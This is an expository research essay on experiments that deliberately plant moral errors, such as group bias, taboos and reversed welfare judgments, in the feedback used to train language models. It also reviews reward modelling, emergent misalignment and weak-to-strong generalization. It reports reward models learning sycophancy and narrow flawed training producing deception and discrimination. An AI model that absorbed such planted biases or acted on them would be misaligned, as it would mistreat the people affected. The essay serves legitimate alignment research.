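# Choosing which moral errors to plant in experiments on how AI models learn values

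## The experiment and the four kinds of error

Developers teach AI language models values largely through feedback. An evaluator, which can be a person, another model or an automatic rule, judges what the model writes, and training adjusts the model so that its later answers get better judgments. Evaluators sometimes make moral mistakes, and a model may learn those mistakes along with the sound judgments.

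Researchers can study how AI models learn values by training a model on moral verdicts, some of them deliberately wrong, and checking how it judges new cases. They have to choose which errors to plant, and there is no agreed list of correct moral verdicts to work from. Four kinds of error are plausible candidates: inconsistent verdicts on equivalent cases, reversed judgments about welfare, bias against a group, and taboos on harmless acts.

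### How feedback teaches values

The simplest feedback is a labelled verdict. Suppose two patients want a clinic's last dose of painkiller. Patient A is in severe pain and patient B is in mild pain. The nurse gives the dose to A, and the evaluator labels the act acceptable. Training on thousands of such cases changes the model's weights (its internal numbers) until it predicts the label from the description.

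Models also learn from comparisons. The evaluator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the reason: nobody can write down precisely what people want from a model's output, so preference data serve as a proxy. Developers often use these choices to build a reward model, which learns to score outputs and whose scores then train another model. The standard formula for turning choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

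P(evaluator prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for evaluators being mistaken, so if they pick the morally worse of two answers 88% of the time, the best fit puts that answer two points ahead, and the model that trains on those scores moves towards it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that a reward model is a proxy and does not measure quality in any absolute sense.

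Some of the evaluators' unreliability can be measured. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, and included the same six comparisons twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, the average participant changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when some features favored one patient and some favored the other. Some of those changes may reflect further thought and others only tiredness, but the choices alone don't show which.

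Other errors consistently favor one kind of answer. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a study of driverless cars, human raters rewarded what looked heroic instead of what led to the best outcome, and the driving agent learned to do the same. AI evaluators can also make errors of this kind. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences that Gemma, a Google model, expressed under the guidance of a written constitution. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), yet the reward model gave it a positive weight. Such errors are easy to learn because training tends to favor a simple bad habit that explains much of the feedback, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). The paper adds that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoid some of its errors but not all.

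### Planting an error

An experimenter who plants errors in feedback knows exactly which verdicts are wrong, which nobody knows with ordinary feedback. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) uses this approach in several kinds of machine learning. It injects a specified bias and keeps an independent ground truth for scoring, which may not be available in real systems.

The moral version starts with a set of cases, each with a clean verdict, which is the one the experimenter would give if no error were planted. The obvious source is ETHICS, a dataset of over 130,000 examples about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). They wanted clear-cut cases and avoided dilemmas. For three of the five areas, five crowdworkers relabelled each example, and it was kept only if at least four agreed.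 Longer stories came from a Reddit forum and were included only if they had at least 100 votes with 95% agreement. The annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain; annotators in India matched the commonsense labels 93.9% of the time.

Agreement of this kind does not make a label correct. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) drew on their training as philosophers to relabel 100 random prompts from each of three areas, and disagreed with 19% of the labels on utilitarianism. (Those prompts ask which of two scenarios is more pleasant, which is a narrow reading of utilitarianism.) *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses ETHICS labels as a working reference, not as objective moral truth. If a tenth of the verdicts in an experiment are planted errors and a fifth of the supposedly clean ones are doubtful, the doubtful verdicts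 outnumber the planted errors, so experimenters need to check the original verdicts by hand before planting any.

Next the experimenter plants errors by changing some of the verdicts according to a known rule. For example, the rule might change 500 verdicts in a training set of 5,000 cases. The experimenter trains one model on this set and a control model on the same cases with all the verdicts unaltered, so that any difference between the two models comes from the planted errors and not from training on moral cases in general.

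The experimenter then gives both models new cases and sorts their answers. Suppose the error would apply to 200 of the new cases. The control model gives the wrong verdict on 10 of them. The model trained on the altered set gives the wrong verdict on 150, the clean verdict on 40, and no usable answer on 10.

- **Reproduction** is the planted verdict on a new case where the error would apply. Here the rate is 75%, against 5% for the control.
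- **Correction** is the clean verdict on such a case despite the feedback. Here it is 20%.
- **Spillover** is a change in the model's behaviour on matters the planted error does not concern, such as its honesty or its medical advice. It needs a separate set of questions.

It is easy to overcount correction, because a model that learned nothing from the training would also keep giving clean verdicts. The experimenter therefore has to show that the model did learn the other 4,500.

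Spillover has the most developed measurements because researchers have studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow flawed data leads to broad bad behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measure it by testing each model on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, before and after training. They drop every test question from the same subject area as the training data, since a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on it has only learned what it was taught. They also track general ability so that they don't mistake lost competence for worse behaviour. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, they trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. A moral experiment can use all of these precautions.

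### Predicting judgments and reasoning well

Planted errors help show whether a model does well on moral cases because it predicts what evaluators will say or because it responds to what makes an act right or wrong. Ordinary tests leave this open. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would not be good at maths, because it would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

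Suppose one model predicts all 5,000 of the evaluator's verdicts perfectly and another judges every case correctly on its merits. They give identical answers on the 4,500 clean cases, so testing on those cases can't tell them apart. They differ only on the 500 cases the evaluator gets wrong. If the experimenter grades both models by the evaluator's verdicts, the first scores 100% and the second 90%, so the better moral judge looks worse. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) found a similar problem outside ethics, where models appeared to perform well with up to 25% of their training labels wrong, as long as the test labels contained the same errors. The experimenter therefore has to grade the models against correct verdicts, including on the 500 cases.

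Other attempts to tell the two apart look at the model's reasoning. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises a worry that Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. The evidence on models' moral reasoning is mixed, though results have improved with newer models and better tests. Kilov and colleagues found that models of the GPT-4o generation matched or beat ordinary people on published moral vignettes, but that several did significantly worse than people at picking out the morally relevant features of new scenarios full of irrelevant detail. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked later models to write checklists of what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, as philosophers had done for an earlier benchmark. The checklists from three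 frontier models captured 84% to 89% of the content of the human ones.

That is good evidence that the models know which considerations matter, but it is not conclusive, because a model that was very good at predicting what philosophers say would write the same checklist.

The same limit applies to a result suggesting that models could correct wrong feedback. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) took models that had only learned to predict text and searched for the set of moral labels that was most coherent according to each model, without using any human labels. On a sample from a large collection of crowdsourced moral judgments, the labels were right at least 81% of the time for all four models, where "right" means agreeing with the crowd. So a model has moral judgments of its own that it could use when feedback is wrong.

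### Four ways to get the clinic wrong

The nurse has given the only dose to patient A, who is in more pain. The clean verdict is that this was acceptable. An experimenter can make the evaluator err about this case in four ways.

In an inconsistency, the evaluator judges the same act differently when it is described differently. If a nurse has only one dose, giving it to A means denying it to B. The evaluator approves of "the nurse gives A the dose" but condemns "the nurse denies B the dose," though the same act cannot be both acceptable and wrong.

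An evaluator with a reversed welfare judgment thinks the nurse should have given the dose to B, who is in less pain. The evaluator considers the right feature of the case, how much each patient suffers, but draws the opposite of the correct conclusion from it.

Group bias leaves most verdicts unchanged. The evaluator approves of the nurse's act unless A belongs to one named group. If A does, the evaluator condemns the act, even though A's pain is just as severe.

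A taboo concerns something that affects nobody. For example, the evaluator approves if the nurse hands over the dose with the right hand but condemns the same act with the left, though the patient fares the same either way.

### Two standards for comparing them

One standard is error confidence, which is how sure we can be that a planted verdict is morally mistaken. We cannot get that confidence from the evaluator's behaviour, because someone with different values could give the same verdicts as someone making a mistake. For example, the raters in *The Ethical Decision Head* were wrong by the study's utilitarian measure, but someone who thinks heroism has moral worth of its own could say that the raters were right and the measure was too narrow.

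The other standard is how informative a model's response to the error is. A response is more informative when it has fewer competing explanations, and an error that scores well on confidence may do badly here. Hardly anyone would defend giving the painkiller to the patient in less pain, so a model that resists this reversed verdict may only be repeating what nearly everyone has written about pain. Its resistance is therefore weak evidence of moral reasoning. The left-hand taboo gives a clearer result. If a model starts condemning left-handed nurses and the control model does not, the feedback is almost certainly the cause. But an evaluator might defend the rule as a custom about respect, which makes it less clear that the verdict was a mistake.

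### What existing experiments cover

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published experiment that trains a model on several of these four kinds of error side by side. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) comes closest, with over 1,200 edits to single moral judgments. An edit might change the model's description of cheating in an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity", and further prompts check whether unrelated judgments have changed too. However, the edits are grouped by four ethical theories rather than by type of error, and some are not errors. For example, one edit changes the model's answer about what funding wildlife conservation protects from "biodiversity" to "tourism", but it may well protect both.

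The rest of the evidence comes from factual, mathematical and advice data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on increasingly wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model reproduced the errors when asked open questions, but it still assigned more probability to the true answers when given multiple-choice options. A moral experiment should therefore ask for verdicts in more than one format, since a model that states the planted verdict in one may still assign more probability to the original verdict in another. Training on wrong mathematics answers also led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and their share rose from 4% with mildly wrong training answers to over 60% with the most wrong ones.

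Results from training on bad advice make it doubtful that more blatant moral errors spill over more. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad misalignment both after training on examples of bad advice and after training with a grader that rewarded it. On average, subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice.

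## Deciding that a verdict is an error without an answer key

The evaluator's behaviour can't show whether a planted verdict is morally mistaken. Researchers who try to infer what people want from their behaviour have described the same problem mathematically.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined trying to find any reasonable account of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks this problem remains wide open, because a perfectly accurate model of someone's behaviour also reproduces their mistakes. An AI meant to do better than the person needs a separate model of which actions are mistakes. Simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another,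 but probably not in tasks such as designing a city.

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proved a result of this kind. They split a person into two parts. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and slips. The behaviour itself is the policy π, which lists the action the person takes in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if

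p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The theorem holds because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is.

In the clinic example, patient A is in more pain and there is only one dose. The evaluator approves of giving A the dose in case 1, where A is outside a certain group, but condemns the same act in case 2, where A belongs to the group. At least four explanations fit these two verdicts.

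| What the evaluator values | How the evaluator reaches a verdict | Mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Approving scores 1 and condemning scores 0 in both cases | Picks the higher score, but switches if A belongs to the group | Case 2 |
| The verdicts actually given score 1 and the alternatives 0 | Picks the higher score | None |
| The verdicts actually given score −1 and the alternatives 0 | Picks the lower score | Both |
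| Every verdict scores 0 | Gives these two verdicts whatever the scores | None |

Most people would choose the first row and call case 2 an error. The second row describes someone who values worse treatment for the group and applies that value flawlessly. Watching the evaluator judge more cases would not help, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. Asking the evaluator would not settle the question either, because the answers are also behaviour that must be interpreted. Mindermann and Armstrong also cite evidence that the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values.

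Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they show that the last three rows are always among the simplest. A program that already produces the verdicts needs only a few more lines to become any of those three. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation for a real person is longer, because it has to specify the form and size of each bias. Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, because reversing both the values and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length.

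Studies that do infer preferences from behaviour succeed by limiting the planners they consider. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, discusses a study of how simulated agents choose restaurants. That study allowed six kinds of planner, none of which worked against the agent's own preferences.

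Mindermann and Armstrong call such limits normative assumptions. These are beliefs that we cannot get from observation, about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is alone. In the clinic, the normative assumption is that a patient's pain matters equally whatever group they belong to. Anyone who accepts this assumption can call the verdict in case 2 an error.

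Like the observer, the model in the experiment has no answer key. Its training set contains cases and verdicts but doesn't mark which verdicts are wrong. If the model corrects the planted errors, it is relying on something beyond the verdicts, such as what it learned earlier from human writing or a tendency to treat rare exceptions as noise.

### Learning a bias from cases with known answers

One way to use a normative assumption is to start from tasks where the person's goal is known. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried this with simulated agents that moved around a grid of good and bad squares. Some agents were biased, for example short-sighted or overconfident. A neural network learned each agent's planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used that planner to infer the rewards in 1,000 other examples.

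Shah and colleagues scored each inference by how much reward someone would collect by acting on it. The average score was 89.5% of the maximum when they learned the bias, 79.7% when they assumed that the agents were rational apart from random slips, and 67.0% when they assumed perfect rationality. However, the learned planners were imprecise. For an agent with no bias, the score was 86.9% with a learned planner and 98.1% with an exact one.

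The moral counterpart of a known reward is a case whose clean verdict nobody seriously disputes. Suppose one patient is in agony and another has a mild headache, and the evaluator condemns treating the patient in agony only when that patient belongs to the group. The experimenter then has good reason to distrust the evaluator's verdicts on group members in closer cases. This inference assumes that the evaluator errs in the same way in clear and close cases. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. The experimenter also needs a reason to treat the clear cases as clear.

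### Five grounds for calling a verdict wrong

Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so justifying them requires some appeal to human judgment. Some grounds for calling a verdict wrong rely on more judgment than others.

Checking for logical conflict requires the fewest moral assumptions. If an evaluator approves of giving A the only dose but condemns denying it to B, at least one verdict is wrong whatever morality requires. The conflict does not show which one, and an evaluator whose verdicts never conflict can still be cruel. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* similarly proposes measuring a model's moral competence by structural conditions, without a human answer key.

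An experimenter can also use a matched pair, two cases that differ only in a feature held to be morally irrelevant. If the verdicts differ, the evaluator is responding to that feature. The experimenter has to defend the claim that the feature is irrelevant, which can be true for one decision and false for another. A patient's age may have no bearing on who should get a painkiller, but many people think it matters for who should get a kidney.

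Another reason to call a verdict an error is that it conflicts with what the philosopher John Rawls called considered judgments. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person arrives at these by dropping moral judgments that change over time, that they hold with little confidence, or that they formed while distraught. The person then looks for principles that explain the remaining judgments, and revises both principles and judgments until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Rawls's criteria would exclude unstable answers like the ones Keswani and colleagues found in their kidney comparisons, but not a prejudice held calmly and confidently for life. Rawls accepted that any considered judgment might need revision.

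Rival moral theories sometimes agree. Utilitarians judge acts by total welfare, Kantians by duty and respect for persons, contractualists by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and virtue ethicists by what a person of good character would do. If all of them reject a planted verdict, the experimenter can treat it as an error without knowing which theory is true. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the theories were independent, though, because philosophers adjust them to fit many of the same considered judgments.

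Finally, the experimenter can stipulate that the verdict is wrong. That is enough to study whether a model picks up a rule from feedback, but it gives no reason to think that a model that rejects the rule has judged better.

### What "error" means on different views of morality

Philosophers also disagree about what a moral error is. This affects how experimenters should describe a result more than which errors they should plant.

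*Against Coercion* (2026) describes moral realism as the view that good and bad are objective properties of things such as persons and actions. For a realist, a planted verdict is an error if it gets those properties wrong, and a model that corrects it has moved closer to the truth. *Against Coercion* also argues that if realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. A planted-error experiment can't confirm that, because a model could make the same correction by repeating what people have written.

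Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept from a suitable standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* traces the idea to Hume's "judicious spectator", who sets aside their own interests and considers how an act affects everyone. On this view, an error is a verdict people would reject from that standpoint. A constructivist can therefore accept that a correction fixes a real error only if the experimenter says which standpoint they used and why it supports the clean verdict.

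Relativists hold that a verdict is right or wrong by the standards of some community or person, so the same taboo can be an error in one place and correct in another. They would see a correction as a move towards one set of standards, such as those of the people who labelled the cases.

Error theorists reject all of these readings. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines error theory as the claim that moral statements are systematically false, often because moral talk presumes objective moral properties that do not exist. If they are right, the clean verdict is no truer than the planted one. They can still accept that two verdicts contradict each other, that an evaluator misunderstood the facts, or that a verdict works against the evaluator's own aims. Non-cognitivists, who think moral statements are neither true nor false, can accept the same three faults. On either view, a correction shows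 which human standards the model follows.

All of them could accept a report that the model gave the verdict supported by a named standard in 80% of cases, despite contrary feedback. They would disagree about whether that made it a better moral judge.

### Why people disagreed with the ETHICS labels

*Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, 2022) shows that a disagreement with a moral label is rarely a plain moral mistake. The paper is mainly about GPT-3, but the researchers also asked crowdworkers to judge short commonsense cases from the ETHICS dataset, collecting three judgments with written reasons for each case. The workers matched the label 93.7% of the time, and the researchers used the reasons to sort the disagreements by cause.

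| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different but reasonable assumption about the case | 44.2% |
| Cultural difference | 11.7% |
| Clicked the wrong answer | 10.9% |
| Plainly wrong, or reasoning that made no sense | 10.2% |
| Misread the case | 7.2% |
| Unclear from the reason given | 5.2% |
| Unclear task instructions | 4.2% |
| Contentious case | 3.7% |
| Lacked factual knowledge | 2.5% |
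| Poorly written case | 1.5% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because five examples had several causes.)

Only about a tenth of the disagreements were plainly wrong. One worker, for example, saw nothing wrong with taking several reams of office paper home to print flyers for a side job. Since the workers disagreed with the label in 6.3% of judgments, plain mistakes made up about 0.6% of all judgments. The paper also puts obvious failures of logic or moral judgment at around 2.5%, without explaining how that figure relates to the table.

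Different assumptions were more than four times as common as plain mistakes. One case describes a landlord who needs to replace elderly tenants because they are feeble. The label is "wrong", but one worker accepted the act because they assumed the tenants were moving voluntarily to safer homes. Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. 90% of raters agreed that it was not wrong for someone to adopt a cat from a shelter, but only 20% did when the case described someone who wanted the cat and so took it from the shelter.

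Cases used to plant errors need to state the relevant facts. If a clinic case does not mention who arrived first, two models may give different verdicts only because their assumptions about the queue differ.

### Agreement, reasons and clear cases

People can agree on a verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three annotators relabel each of 500 ETHICS cases, chosen because they depended on moral considerations. The annotators agreed on 88.1% of verdicts, but when they judged a commonsense case wrong, the overlap between their reasons was only 0.42, where 1 means identical sets of reasons. An experimenter should collect reasons as well as verdicts, because the reason a verdict is wrong determines which new cases the error covers. If a panel condemns a nurse's lie because it broke a promise, lies that break no promise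 may not be cases of the same error.

Agreement also depends on the question. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed closely on what would benefit the person described (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on which action was preferable (about 0.32 to 0.36). An experimenter can thus be fairly sure who gains and loses in a case and still be unsure which act is right.

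Some disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that a model can learn the patterns in individual annotators' moral classifications, which a single majority label hides. Other disagreement comes from vague instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave people and 13 language models the same political texts and coding rules, and found that clarifying a vague rule raised agreement among the people and between people and models. The texts were not moral cases, but vague moral questions probably lower agreement too.

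Statistical methods can estimate which annotators are reliable, but they need normative assumptions too. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) uses one such method to study how well people and models detect moral content in text. The method starts from a weak prior assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. If most of a panel shared a prejudice, such a method would tend to rate the dissenters as unreliable.

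Cases that are clear to people are usually clear to models. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) describes a 2023 survey of 28 models on about 1,400 scenarios, half of them clear and half ambiguous. Most models chose the commonsense option in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models matched people where human agreement typically exceeded 90%, but often departed from the majority on contested trade-offs.

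Models sometimes disagree with a verdict that most people share. In Shi and Scherrer's survey, 11 of the 28 models chose to fake a foul in a basketball game, although the annotators considered that scenario clear. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) found a larger disagreement in online advice, where commenters often told the poster to leave a bad situation and models were more cautious. The gap between commenters and models grew from 0.17 on posts where at least half of the comments favoured leaving to 0.34 where at least 80% did. An untouched model may therefore not give the clean verdict even when people agree on it, so the experimenter has to check each case on the control model.

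### A screening procedure

These findings suggest a way to screen candidate errors before training. The experimenter should start with more candidates than the experiment needs, since many will fail.

1. **Write the best defence of the planted verdict.** Someone other than the designer should do this. If the planted verdict favours patient B, who is in less pain, the defence might be that B had waited longer or that A's pain would soon pass. Both defences add a fact, so the experimenter rewrites the case to say that the patients arrived together and that their pain would last equally long. A good defence that adds no facts is a reason to drop the case.
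2. **Check the rival theories.** The experimenter works out how a utilitarian, a Kantian, a contractualist and a virtue ethicist would judge the rewritten case, and drops it if any of them has a serious argument for the planted verdict.
3. **Ask a diverse panel.** Members judge the case, read the defence and judge it again, giving a reason and a level of confidence each time. Some weeks later they repeat the task, so that the experimenter can set aside unstable judgments, as Rawls recommended.
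4. **Apply an exclusion rule fixed in advance.** The rule might drop any case where fewer than 18 of 20 members reject the planted verdict after reading the defence, or where most members from one culture accept it.

*Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* argues for using the public's judgments about cases, because philosophers' commitment to their own principles can bias theirs. But the members of a panel drawn from one public can all miss the same error. Machidon and colleagues note that their annotators had a broadly Central European background, and they treat the majority verdict as a reference point, not as moral truth.

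The exclusion rule is meant to remove what *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) calls no-consensus questions, which have several valid answers. Any cut-off is partly arbitrary, so the experimenter should repeat the analysis with looser and stricter ones. *Recognition Without Authorization* did this with cut-offs from 50% to 90%.

Screening makes the experimenter's normative assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them, but even a unanimous panel can be wrong. A very strict screening rule keeps only the most obvious errors, and correcting those is the least informative response a model can give.

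### How doubtful errors weaken a result

Some doubtful cases will survive any screening, and their number limits what a result can show. Let q be the share of planted verdicts that are truly wrong, and let d be the share on which the trained model departs from the planted verdict. If each case allows only two verdicts, every departure is either a real correction or a new mistake on a case where the planted verdict was right after all. New mistakes can make up at most 1 − q of the cases, so the share of real corrections is at least

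d − (1 − q) = d + q − 1

Suppose the model departs from 80 of 100 planted verdicts. If 95 of the 100 are truly wrong, at most 5 departures can be new mistakes, so at least 75 are real corrections. If only 70 are truly wrong, as many as 30 departures can be new mistakes, and only 50 are guaranteed to be real corrections. When the share of verdicts the model departs from (d) and the share that are truly wrong (q) add up to 1 or less, no real corrections are guaranteed.

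These are worst cases. If the model's departures were unrelated to which planted verdicts were wrong, the expected number of real corrections would be 76 in the first example and 56 in the second. The experimenter does not know q, and panel agreement does not measure it directly, since a verdict that 90% of a panel rejects does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being wrong. Reporting the guarantee for several values of q is therefore safer.

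The calculation also changes when one rule produces all the planted verdicts. Suppose an experimenter is 70% sure that a taboo on using the left hand is mistaken. Then there is a 70% chance that all 100 verdicts are wrong and a 30% chance that none are. The model's 80 departures are either all corrections or all new mistakes, and dropping individual cases will not make the experimenter any surer which, so they have to defend the claim that the rule itself is mistaken.

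## How the pattern of an error affects whether a model learns it

Two evaluators can make the same number of mistakes but teach a model different things. Suppose a biased evaluator and a tired one each judge 10,000 clinic cases and get 1,000 wrong. The biased evaluator condemns the nurse for treating the patient in more pain whenever that patient belongs to a certain group, which happens in 1,000 cases. The tired evaluator makes mistakes at random. A model trained on the biased evaluator's verdicts can learn to condemn nurses for treating members of that group. A model trained on the tired evaluator's verdicts will probably learn to approve of treating whoever is in more pain, because most of the verdicts are right and nothing in a case predicts whether its verdict is wrong.

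The biased evaluator's error is coherent, meaning it follows one rule and a model can predict it from the case. Its cue, the feature a model can use to predict the error, is the patient's group, whereas the tired evaluator's errors have no cue.

### The cost of ignoring a cue

Training usually raises the probability that a model gives to the verdicts in its data. The standard measure of how far the model falls short is a cost in bits:

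cost of a verdict = −log₂(probability the model gave to that verdict)

A verdict takes 0 bits to encode if the model gave it a probability of 100%, 1 bit at 50%, and about 3.3 bits at 10%.

Suppose a model ignores the patient's group and gives the clean verdict a probability of 90% in all 10,000 cases. Its log loss is 0.152 bits on each of the 9,000 clean verdicts, or about 1,370 bits, and 3.32 bits on each of the 1,000 planted verdicts, or about 3,320 bits. The total is about 4,700 bits, or 0.47 bits per verdict. No other fixed level of confidence gives a lower total. At 99% confidence, for example, the total rises to about 6,800 bits, because the loss on each planted verdict is much higher.

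A model that has learned the cue can predict every verdict. If it gives each one a probability of 99.9%, its total loss is about 14 bits, so training strongly favors learning the bias.

The tired evaluator's errors follow no rule that a model could learn. A large model could memorise which 1,000 of the 10,000 verdicts were wrong, but specifying them takes nearly 4,700 bits. Memorising therefore saves no bits overall, and it doesn't help the model predict verdicts on new cases.

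A rule also takes some bits to describe. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the lowest total of two costs:

total cost = cost of describing the rule + cost of the verdicts given the rule

Describing the rule takes a fixed number of bits, while the number needed to encode the verdicts grows with the amount of data. If the group cue takes 500 bits to describe, learning it is not worthwhile with 1,000 verdicts, because it saves only about 470 bits. It becomes worthwhile at about 1,070 verdicts, and with 10,000 it saves far more than 500 bits. Marty and colleagues tested this idea on images of handwritten digits that also carried colors and watermarks related to the correct answer. As the amount of data grew, neural networks switched from one feature to another in the order the theory predicted.

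These numbers are useful for comparing patterns of error, but an experimenter can't use them to predict how many cases a real model will need. How much new information a model needs to learn a rule depends on its earlier training, and a language model whose training data mentioned a group many times needs little to single it out.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that models often learned a cue-marked pattern only when their training data also contained similar clean cases that lacked the cue. Without such cases, a model cannot tell whether the pattern applies only when the cue is present or to the whole task. The effect was usually strongest when the marked cases were neither very rare nor nearly all of the data. An experimenter who plants a group bias should therefore include many similar clean cases about patients outside the group.

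### Equal accuracy, different results

The best-known experiments on this question come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

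The student is the strong model trained on the weak supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, has a PGR of 0.

In a planted-error experiment, the evaluator takes the place of the weak supervisor and the control model provides the ceiling. On cases where the error applies, the evaluator never gives the clean verdict, so PGR is the trained model's correction rate divided by the control model's rate of clean verdicts. If those rates are 20% and 95%, PGR is about 0.21.

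Burns and colleagues devoted an appendix to the pattern of the supervisor's errors. In one test, the supervisors and students were linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers, or features, as input. Each supervisor used only some of the features of a GPT-4-family model, while each student used all of them and so could copy its supervisor exactly. The students did little better than their supervisors. They also agreed with the supervisors' labels more often than those labels were right, so they had learned some of the mistakes.

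The researchers then replaced these labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until the accuracy was the same as before. This time the students became substantially more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The students were about as accurate as the original supervisor, so they had learned the systematic errors but not the random ones.

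Another test compared six patterns of error in ordinary language tasks, all with the same error rate:

- the weak model's own mistakes
- random errors
- errors on the longest examples
- errors on the shortest examples
- errors where the strong model was least confident
- errors where the strong model was most confidently correct

Burns and colleagues found that recovery varied widely between these patterns. Students learned errors especially quickly when the errors were on the longest examples. When the errors were the weak model's own, students often did better than their supervisor early in training and then began to copy it. An experiment on moral errors should therefore test the model at several points during training, because a single test at the end could miss that early advantage.

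In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding to every question a sentence that stated the weak model's answer and asked the student what it thought. The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. Even a training method that rewarded students for confidence in their own answers recovered only 0.046 of the gap, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. Moral cases should therefore not mention what the evaluator thinks, or a model may learn only to repeat it.

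Later work supports the conclusion that accuracy is a poor guide to what a student learns. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) proved for a simple class of learners that a supervisor's value depends on what remains of its errors after the student has learned from them. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that with 30% of labels wrong, the loss was 3.9 percentage points when the wrong labels were spread evenly over the possible answers and 7.0 points when they came from the answers most similar to the right one. When every wrong label pointed to a single rival answer, the loss was 13.2 points greater than when they were spread evenly.

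### Why students don't always copy their teachers

In *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, Demski (2025) compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. The reader considers only grammatical sentences, and the typos fit none of them, so the reader learns roughly what the author meant. According to the theory that Demski discusses, a student corrects a teacher's mistake when copying the mistake would also make the student wrong on similar cases that the teacher got right. *Trust Functions* (2026) gives a similar summary of recent theory, in which students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows correction.

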